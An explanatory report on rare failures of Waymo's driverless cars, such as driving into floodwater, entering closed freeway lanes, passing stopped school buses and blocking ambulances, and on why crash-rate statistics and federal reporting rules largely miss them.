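# Rare failures of self-driving cars that crash statistics miss: flooded roads, wet concrete and emergency scenes

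## What a rare failure is, and how a driverless car decides what to do

On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept an empty driverless taxi into Salado Creek, hurting nobody (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). The car belonged to Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

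An empty car in a creek would hardly affect a crash rate. The headline rates on Waymo's safety page cover crashes in which someone is injured or an airbag goes off, per million miles, and the page compares them with the rates for human drivers. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The San Antonio car adds nothing to the 0.67 because it was empty. San Antonio is also missing from the data, because the 271.3 million miles behind the figures all come from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

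In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software together, does all the driving. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers, and the company that operates it usually owns it too. A rare failure is a mistake a driverless car makes in a situation it seldom meets, such as water over the road or a fire engine parked across two lanes. The car can make such a mistake even when nothing on it is broken. Engineers use the term functional insufficiency when the system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation.

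### The driving loop

According to Waymo's description of its system, the company maps the lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks in a new area before its cars carry passengers there. The car finds its exact position by matching its sensor data against this map, because satellite signals can drop out. The map shows the road under ordinary conditions, so information about anything temporary has to come from the sensors or a timely map update.

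The car then senses its surroundings. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives a three-dimensional picture by day or night. Cameras, 29 of them on Waymo's Jaguars, detect traffic lights and construction zones from hundreds of metres away. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The sensors overlap by design, so that lidar and radar can compensate when rain, grime or ice limits a camera (Waymo, 2026). Waymo (2024) also lists external microphones among the sensors. Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras, according to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo's comparison of the two companies.

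The software must now combine video, laser point clouds and radar images, which Waymo (2021) called very different types of data, into one account of what the objects in the scene are and where the road is free. Engineers could list by hand what to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argued that no such list is enough to make a good driver, and Waymo's model instead learns from data how to represent each object. This helps in rare situations because a learned representation can include details that nobody thought to list, though presumably only those that mattered in the training data.

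A driverless car also has to work out what the objects it recognises mean for the drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce objects and labels. The slower one is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini and tuned it on driving data to handle rare and complex scenes. The company gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so software that looked only for obstacles would drive past, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Standing water and wet concrete pose a similar difficulty because there may be nothing sticking up from the road.

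In the prediction step that follows, the software estimates several paths that each nearby person or vehicle might take next. A cyclist's will differ from a truck's. In the planning step, the software chooses the car's own lane, speed and steering. All of this runs on board, on smaller models that Waymo trains to imitate its largest ones, which are too big to make decisions in real time.

A separate layer of software checks the planned path before the car follows it. Independent collision-avoidance systems also detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and can brake if the main system does not respond. These safeguards seem well suited to avoiding objects. It is less clear how much they help with a closed lane or a flooded dip, since the car may be able to drive into either without hitting anything.

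### Operating limits, remote assistance and the fallback stop

The simplest way to deal with a situation that the car handles badly is to keep the car out of it. Every ADS has an "operational design domain", which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is approved to drive. A company can change these limits within hours. Waymo narrowed its own on the day of the San Antonio flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Regulators can change the limits too. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving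 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A limit helps only if someone knows in time where the dangerous condition is. On 6 November Waymo made a change meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Within days three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

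Within its operating limits, a car that cannot resolve a situation can request remote assistance from staff who answer its queries or suggest a path, normally without steering it. Waymo listed more remote assistance capability among its remedies in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns cars that drove at speed through freeway construction zones. The weakness of remote assistance is that the car has to detect a problem before it requests help. If its software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will not send a request unless staff or some other check notices the error first.

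If the car cannot safely continue, it makes a fallback stop, which engineers call reaching a "minimal risk condition". Waymo's cars have a second computer that runs all the time and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects that the first has failed. They also have backup systems for braking, steering and power. These backups protect against broken parts but don't ensure that the car stops in a good place. For example, stopping outside a fire station can cause serious problems, even if the same stop would be harmless on a quiet side street.

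### The long tail

The long tail is the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but that together come up regularly for a large fleet. A related term, "edge case", means a situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers had in mind. Its use is often contentious, especially when companies apply it to emergencies, which happen every day in a big city.

People use "rare" in several senses. A situation may be rare per mile driven or rare in the training data that the developer has collected or made, and it can be one without the other. Waymo uses text prompts to change the weather or the time of day in simulated scenes, so a situation that cars hardly ever meet on the road can be common in training. Something that is ordinary in one city may also be scarce in data from others. Waymo had operated in San Antonio only since February when the April storms came.

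A situation that is rare for one driver can be common for a fleet, because the fleet drives much farther. If a situation occurs once per million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 83 years, on average. Waymo's fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, by Waymo's count, and about 6 million a week by late November, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet would encounter the same situation about six times a week.

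If a situation occurs at rate r per mile and the fleet drives M miles, the expected number of encounters is r × M. If encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has had none is e^(−rM). After 271.3 million miles, a fleet has about a 7% chance of never having met a situation that occurs once per 100 million miles, and about a 76% chance for one that occurs once per billion miles.

This last figure is what makes the tail long. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and that each occurs once per billion miles. One or another of them would then occur once per million miles, so a fleet of Waymo's present size would meet one about six times a week. After 271.3 million miles, the fleet would still not have met about 760 of the 1,000 kinds, so roughly three in four of its next encounters would be with a kind new to it. Even after a billion miles, it would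 not have met more than a third of them. Nobody knows the true number of kinds, but the general result, that the tail shrinks slowly with experience, does not depend much on it.

These sums rely partly on an assumption of independence, which is false for several of the failures that matter most. Storms and power cuts occur unevenly over time. A fleet may go for months without meeting a flooded road and then meet dozens in one evening, with many cars in the same few neighbourhoods.

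Many of the encounters will also involve an empty car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. So a fleet can get a situation wrong fairly often before anyone inside a car is hurt.

### Four ways of going wrong

It is useful to sort these failures by what goes wrong, because the remedies differ.

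In some rare failures, the car does not recognise the hazard. Waymo told NHTSA that on six occasions in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Better perception would help, and so would giving the cars information about closures in advance, since the road authority had planned these.

In other failures, the software recognises the hazard but gives something else priority. The clearest case involves school buses. When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and wait. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but they also had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking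 the bus, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Better cameras would not have prevented the failure, because the software had already detected the bus.

The San Antonio car may belong with the school bus cases, since it detected the water, slowed down and kept going. But Waymo left the cause blank on its NHTSA recall form, so it is hard to tell what outweighed the water, if anything did. Even the company cannot always tell whether a car failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it and chose wrongly. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area. Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

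Another kind of failure is stopping where a stop does harm. In early March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin (The Verge Today, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, 2026). A stationary car hits nothing, and its passengers are probably as safe as they can be, but it puts at risk the person waiting for help, who may be several streets away.

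Finally, many cars can fail together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but one company's robotaxis share software, so the same fault can be present in many of them, as the school bus fault was in 3,067. The common cause can also lie outside the cars, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled. An average per mile describes such events badly because it is the same whether a hundred cars stall over a year, which is a nuisance, or in the same hour, which can close streets.

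These categories are rough. The school bus fault was one of ranking, but it also affected many cars at once, and at least one recall does not fit well in any category. That recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car. According to The Straits Times, the car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, so the trouble began after the car had recognised the officer and acted on the directions.

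## Why crash statistics miss these failures

Analysts count crashes, divide by the miles driven and compare the resulting rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate for human drivers on similar roads. Failures such as driving onto a flooded road or blocking an ambulance can be missed at any of these steps. A failure may not qualify as a crash, it may barely change a rate calculated over millions of ordinary miles, or there may be no figure for human drivers to compare it with.

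### What companies have to report

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires makers and operators of automated driving systems to report certain crashes on public roads. The crash count starts from these reports. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes this version of the order as significantly easier on companies in some respects, but with the same basic structure.

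The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes another vehicle's collision if the robotaxi's braking or steering allegedly contributed to it, even if the robotaxi hit nothing. The ADS must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so handing control to a human at the last second does not remove the duty to report.

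| Deadline | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployment, or damage that leads to a tow |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |
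| No report | Damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle hit the robotaxi, and any event without an impact |

A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order works well for serious crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). The order also covers very minor crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Austin, where two tyres of a Waymo car touched a flat wooden object in the road. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them, according to ConsumerAffairs'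 *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

A company has to report a scratch that its car leaves on a parked van, but unless there is an impact, it doesn't have to report a car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes, passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or stalls at a dark junction.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the next month the company paused freeway service there and in other cities. Yet the federal crash data showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to *Data*, a news article from Tucson on the company's record.

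The San Antonio flood is harder to classify. Floodwater is not a road user or, in the ordinary sense, property, though the car may well have struck something on its way into the creek. If that made the event a crash, a tow would have triggered the five-day deadline. It is unclear whether Waymo filed a crash report. NHTSA learned of the event anyway because Waymo filed a recall on 30 April, ten days after the flood, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported. Even if the crash data includes the flood, it presumably lists the severity as "property damage" with no reported injury, the same as for the incident with the flat wooden object in Austin.

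A reader of the data would need the narrative to tell these two apart. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential both the narrative and whether the car was within its operating limits, which are probably the most useful fields on the form for rare failures. The agency reserves the right to consider and investigate incidents without a crash, but under this order it has to learn of them in other ways, such as from complaints, news reports or the city records covered in a later section.

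### What Waymo's results establish

Waymo bases its own safety figures on its federal crash reports, excluding crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was parked in a valid space. Police records of human crashes omit such vehicles, so including them would make the comparison with human drivers unfair to Waymo. But the comparison then misses one kind of harm from a badly placed stop, when drivers swerve around a stationary robotaxi and hit each other.

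The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the benchmark because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

The latest results run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. All rates are crashes per million miles.

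| Outcome | Waymo | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculates its intervals with an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The intervals above use the same method on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, so they may differ slightly from those in its charts. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be nearly three times the estimate, but that would still be about a seventh of the human rate.

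On ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver, regardless of who was at fault. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with no one aboard to be hurt, but that doesn't explain the gap either. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

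Independent research by the IIHS also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The researchers compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, according to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

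It is reasonable to doubt the benchmark, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, often in old cars. Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes hurt people less. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, partly addresses the concern about old cars. It compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles from recent model years and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo.

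The results don't cover other companies. Operators must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

Crash statistics also reveal very little about rare failures, as Waymo's last two sets of results show. The earlier set ran to the end of March 2026 and covered 220.6 million miles. In the next three months, Waymo lost a car to the flood in San Antonio, recalled 3,791 cars over flooded roads, and stopped freeway service because of construction zones. Over the same period, its reduction in injury crashes went from 81.9% to 82.1%, and its reduction in serious ones from 94.1% to 94.8%. There is no reason to think these figures are wrong. They cover only surface streets in five areas, which don't include San Antonio, and the failures seem to have injured hardly anyone.

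### How little a clean record rules out

A failure may still be possible even if a fleet has driven n miles without it, and it is useful to know how common it could be.

If a failure occurs at rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), as in the earlier sums on the long tail. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have given this clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they would not reject satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about three failures per n miles, a result known as the "rule of three".

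If a failure never occurred in the 170 million miles covered by an earlier Waymo update, it could still occur as often as once per 57 million miles. For the latest 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is once per 90 million miles. The fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week from the end of March to the end of June 2026. At that pace, a failure that occurs once per 90 million miles would happen roughly every 23 weeks.

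The rule also helps interpret some of Waymo's own figures. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it has had none in either city. Its fleet has driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which puts the upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate at 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta it has driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore cannot show that the cars are better than people at avoiding serious injuries.

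The bound is often weaker than the total mileage suggests. Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware versions, a common practice in this kind of research that gives the comparison more statistical power. But a new release can introduce a fault, as the school bus case shows, and miles driven on older software provide no evidence about it. After one week on a new release, a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week can only rule out failures more frequent than about one in 1.3 million miles.

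Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this sort of calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when driverless fleets were tiny. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a fleet would have had to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12 and a half years to do this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the public began using the cars.

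Waymo's fleet had driven almost that far (271.3 million miles) by June 2026, and at that spring's pace it would drive another 275 million miles in about 16 months. The original calculation does not apply directly, because Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to the incident report described in *Data*. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same mileage, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Deaths are still the easier problem statistically, because everyone counts them and the human rate is known.

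A clean record means very little for a small fleet. In Singapore, 30 self-driving vehicles covered 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026 without injuring anyone, according to *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is about 118,000 miles, so the true rate could still be as high as one injury crash per 39,000 miles, about seven times the human benchmark for Waymo's American cities. Singapore's Land Transport Authority makes the same mileage more informative by also publishing incidents without a collision. In one, a vehicle braked as it approached a green light, forcing two vehicles behind it to brake as well. Nobody was hurt, but the authorities found that the self-driving vehicle had committed a traffic violation.

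### How ordinary miles hide a hazard

The rule of three applies to failures that have not happened yet. Even a failure that happens every time a certain situation arises can have little effect on the average if that situation makes up a small share of the driving.

Nobody has published the share of miles driven on flooded lanes, and it must vary a great deal between cities and seasons. If it were one in a million, 170 million miles would include 170 flooded miles. A system that drove into the water on every one of them would fail on 100% of flooded miles but only once per million miles overall.

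Most of those failures would not injure anyone. If one in 20 did, Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. Waymo would then have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer. Even if every flooded mile led to an injury crash, which would be a disaster, the rate would rise to 1.67, still 56% below the human benchmark.

If a is the crash rate on ordinary miles, b is the rate on hazardous miles, and s is the share of miles that are hazardous, the overall rate is (1 − s) × a + s × b. When s is one in a million, b has to be enormous to change the overall rate noticeably.

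The formula also shows why a good average may not carry over to a new city. If flooded lanes were ten times as common there, the same software, with the same one-in-20 chance of injury, would add 0.5 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.05. The benchmark would presumably rise too, by an unknown amount, because people also crash on flooded roads.

One remedy is to calculate a separate crash rate for flooded roads, which requires knowing how many miles are driven on them. A company could probably measure this for its own cars, if they reliably recognised standing water, but the figure is missing for human drivers. Waymo explains that public mileage data are annual averages, so it cannot adjust even for the time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Mileage on flooded lanes would be much harder to obtain.

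### Harm away from the car, and the missing human benchmark

A crash rate includes only harm from impacts. Waymo's analysis covers the risk of someone hitting a robotaxi stopped in the road, and the human benchmark also includes crashes with stopped vehicles. But if a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the patient inside has not been in a crash, and the federal form has no field for how the delay affected them.

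The harm caused by delaying emergency crews would be hard to record in any case. A two-minute delay may matter a great deal in a cardiac arrest but not for a broken wrist, and doctors can seldom say afterwards what an earlier arrival would have changed. Firefighters or paramedics can log that a car was in the way and for how long, but not whether the delay made an injury worse. The harm is also hard to record when stalled cars fill a street during a blackout, because many small delays add up and some of them may affect people in urgent need.

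Even if a city had a complete log showing one blocked emergency vehicle per million robotaxi miles, it would be hard to say whether that rate was good or bad. Human drivers also block ambulances, drive into floodwater and ignore closure signs, but no public agency appears to count how often they do so per mile. Human benchmarks come mainly from police crash records, which seldom include these events. Comparison is difficult even for very small crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can currently estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty.

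Because of this gap, neither a fire chief's list of blocked engines nor a company's excellent injury record can show whether robotaxis are better or worse than the drivers they replace. Miles may also be the wrong denominator. For emergency scenes, it would make more sense to measure what share of encounters went badly, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Companies could count their cars' encounters from sensor logs, but someone would have to observe a large sample of human drivers to count theirs.

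### The case for relying on crash rates

Injuries and deaths are the worst harm that cars do, and a measure of road safety ought to give them the most weight. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, including 55 fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo estimated earlier, when its fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, that it prevented roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. It would take a great many stalled cars to outweigh that benefit, but how much weight rare failures deserve depends partly on values, which a later section covers.

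Crash counts are also more consistent than the alternatives. Every company uses the same legal definition of a crash and faces fines for omissions. The injury figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, and they don't depend on judgments about fault. Waymo publishes the report numbers and mileage behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. Complaints and news stories depend on who happened to be watching, and people are more likely to film a robotaxi in an awkward place than a delivery van. Dividing crashes by miles driven keeps a growing fleet from looking more dangerous just because it has more cars.

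Even dilution is partly desirable, because an average weights each hazard by the injuries it has caused. If flooded roads barely change the injury rate, they have injured few people so far, and a measure of past harm should reflect that.

The argument is weaker when people use the average injury rate to predict future harm. The car in San Antonio was empty, but the next one may have a family in it. An injury rate doesn't distinguish between a failure that could never have hurt anyone and one that was harmless only by luck. Dangerous failures will eventually raise the rate, but only after enough people have been hurt.

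Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This seems a fair criticism of how companies can use the figures, but it does not invalidate the injury results. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, whose researchers found the lower crash rate, warns that the present system of data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion, Infobae reports.

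Waymo says it judges whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using a structured argument called a safety case, and checks that judgement afterwards against crash data. For a failure that rarely ends in a crash, such as driving past a closure sign, the crash data could stay favourable for years while the cars kept making the mistake.

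## Driving into floodwater

A driverless car that comes to a flooded road has to detect the water and then determine whether it can get through. Researchers have made some progress on detecting the water. Determining whether the car can get through is harder, and a mistake there was at least part of what went wrong in San Antonio.

### How water affects the sensors

Lidar detects surfaces from the laser light they send back to the sensor. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters each pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the car. Water absorbs most pulses or reflects them away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the data, according to *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), a study of self-navigating boats. Foam and wakes return some light, but as noisy, scattered points. The problem is worse for a car because its lidar hits the water at a shallow angle. A pulse sent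 from two metres above the road meets the surface 50 metres ahead at about 2 degrees, so smooth water directs nearly all the reflected light away from the car.

Calm water can also reflect lidar pulses like a mirror. If a pulse bounces off the water, hits a bridge and returns the same way, the lidar records a false point, called a ghost, as far below the surface as the bridge is above it. The usual way to remove ghosts is to compare each one with the real object, but a moving lidar seldom captures both at once, according to *Ghost-FWL* (2026).

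Cameras have trouble with water because its appearance varies. It may reflect the sky or a row of parked cars, or show only brown mud. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told a local broadcaster that heavy rain also makes it harder to estimate distances from camera images, and that radar does no better than lidar on water (summarised in CSBN News, 2026). Overlapping sensors help less here because water can cause trouble for cameras, lidar and radar at once.

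Developers also have little public data to learn from. An earlier benchmark of 985 puddle images became inaccessible when its hosting service shut down. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) released what they believe is the first driving dataset to combine several types of sensor on flooded roads. They drove a Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe at five places around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after a major flood in early 2025, and later recorded four of them again when they were dry.

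The researchers then tested existing image-recognition programs on the flooded scenes. They scored each program by "intersection over union", which is the area that the program correctly marked as water divided by the area that either the program or the human labelers marked as water. A program that marks exactly half of a flood and nothing else scores 50%. These are the results for the two programs that the researchers found most promising.

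| Location | DeepLab V3 with a unit that looks for reflections | V-Flood, built for urban floods |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Cotton (puddles) | 86.9% | 30.3% |
| Cambogan (flood) | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| Holmview (flood) | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| Pullenvale (running stream) | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Dairy Creek (flood) | 6.9% | 43.4% |

The 86.9% score is misleading because the researchers had trained DeepLab on the Mount Cotton images. No program scored above 44% on a place missing from its training images. Even these scores may be too high, since an image without water is scored 100% if the program correctly detects none.

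The programs detected water much better at close range than at a distance, which is a serious weakness on a fast road. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 13 metres from 20 mph. The programs also raised false alarms over shadows and uneven road surfaces, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

Flooding also made it harder for software to recognise a location. Eight programs that identify a location from a photograph were right every time on the dry roads. On the flooded ones, seven of them were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time on average, and the eighth about 82 percent.

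None of this research tested Waymo's cars, which have better sensors and far more training data than a university team can collect. But it suggests that detecting water is still an open research problem, and that a good result on one flooded street is weak evidence of how a system will perform on another.

### Why depth is hard to judge

Whether a car can safely cross floodwater depends mainly on depth and current, so even a perfect outline of the water is not enough to decide. Fairly small differences in depth matter. A watertight car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers 9 square metres of road floats once the water is about 24 centimetres above its underside (2.2 ÷ 9 = 0.24 metres). A current can push it sideways in shallower water, because buoyancy takes weight off the tyres.

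Water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or fast currents (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026).

A map of the dry road could help a car estimate the water's depth. Still water is level, so its depth at any point is the height of the waterline minus the height of the road there. If the water's edge crosses the road at a height of 10.0 metres and the bottom of the dip is at 9.4 metres, the water is 60 centimetres deep at its deepest point. Malone and colleagues included their dry recordings partly so that others could develop map-based methods. But the calculation depends on finding the water's edge, and it can fail when a mistake is most dangerous, if the flood has washed away the road or is flowing quickly across it.

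A self-driving car could also estimate depth from the scene as a person might, for instance from how far up a parked car's wheels the water reaches. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes a vision-language model that estimates depth from photographs. Simple prompts worked better for shallow floods, and step-by-step reasoning prompts worked better for deep ones. The model handles only still images and needs more computing hardware than a typical car carries, though the paper suggests running just the part of the network that holds most of the depth information.

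According to the same paper, current perception systems are "largely blind to standing water" and cannot estimate its depth, so automated driving systems typically exclude flooded roads from the conditions they are designed to operate in. "Largely blind" is too strong for Waymo's software, which detected the water in San Antonio.

### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The San Antonio airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that Monday, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

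According to the recall report NHTSA published, the car that ended up in Salado Creek came to a flooded section it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

So the software had enough information to slow the car, and the failure was in how it responded as well as in any misjudgement of the depth. A better depth estimate might have stopped the car. Even without one, a rule against entering water the car cannot assess might have done the same. Slowing down is reasonable at a large puddle, where the main danger is losing grip at speed, but it helps little in a current strong enough to move the car.

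Waymo defined the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for such water on "higher speed roadways", but did not explain why speed mattered. One plausible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and the software may have given that risk too much weight. A later section covers the general problem of how a car should choose between stopping and continuing.

The company had some warning. About two weeks earlier, another of its empty cars got stranded in floodwater elsewhere in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). The previous September, Waymo cars carrying passengers got stuck during a storm in Phoenix, Government Technology reported. Nobody was hurt, and crews towed the cars out.

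### The recall and its temporary remedy

On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 of the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems in vehicles capable of driving without a human, because they shared the faulty behaviour. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no customers to notify and didn't need to bring the cars into a workshop.

Waymo's interim remedy was the tighter weather and map limits for higher-speed roads that it had set on the day of the flood. These limits restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain, according to the company's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

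Nothing in the recall report suggests that the interim remedy made the cars better at judging water. A car that reached a flooded road despite the restrictions could presumably make the same mistake again.

Waymo had used a similar restriction in December 2025, when it paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Such restrictions can work well if the warning comes early enough for the cars to leave the area or park somewhere dry before the water rises. They don't help when a flood arrives without a warning or covers a road that the map does not mark as risky.

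### Atlanta, 20 May 2026

A month after the San Antonio flood, a sudden storm hit Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets flooded before any flash flood advisory had gone out (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One car had to be recovered, and the company said the storm "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Footage showed a car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

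Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was riding in a Waymo that day. Her commute, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times.

The first time, the car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, stopped abruptly and stayed put for five to ten minutes before driving out on its own. It then came to a flooded road under a bridge, where other cars were getting through fairly easily on the left. The Waymo took the right-hand lane, which had more water, and an agent had to reverse it again. Knudsen finished her journey in a car with a human driver.

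This single ride shows several faults besides the one in the recall. The car park was a bad choice for a fallback stop. At Morehouse College, the car did not slow down, which suggests that it had not recognised the water or had taken it for a shallow puddle. Under the bridge, the traffic in the next lane was a good clue to the water's depth, but the car either missed it or gave it too little weight. The recall also concerned only higher-speed roads, not places like a church car park. It is unclear whether the agent steered the car directly or gave it a path to follow, but either way the car needed a person's help to get out.

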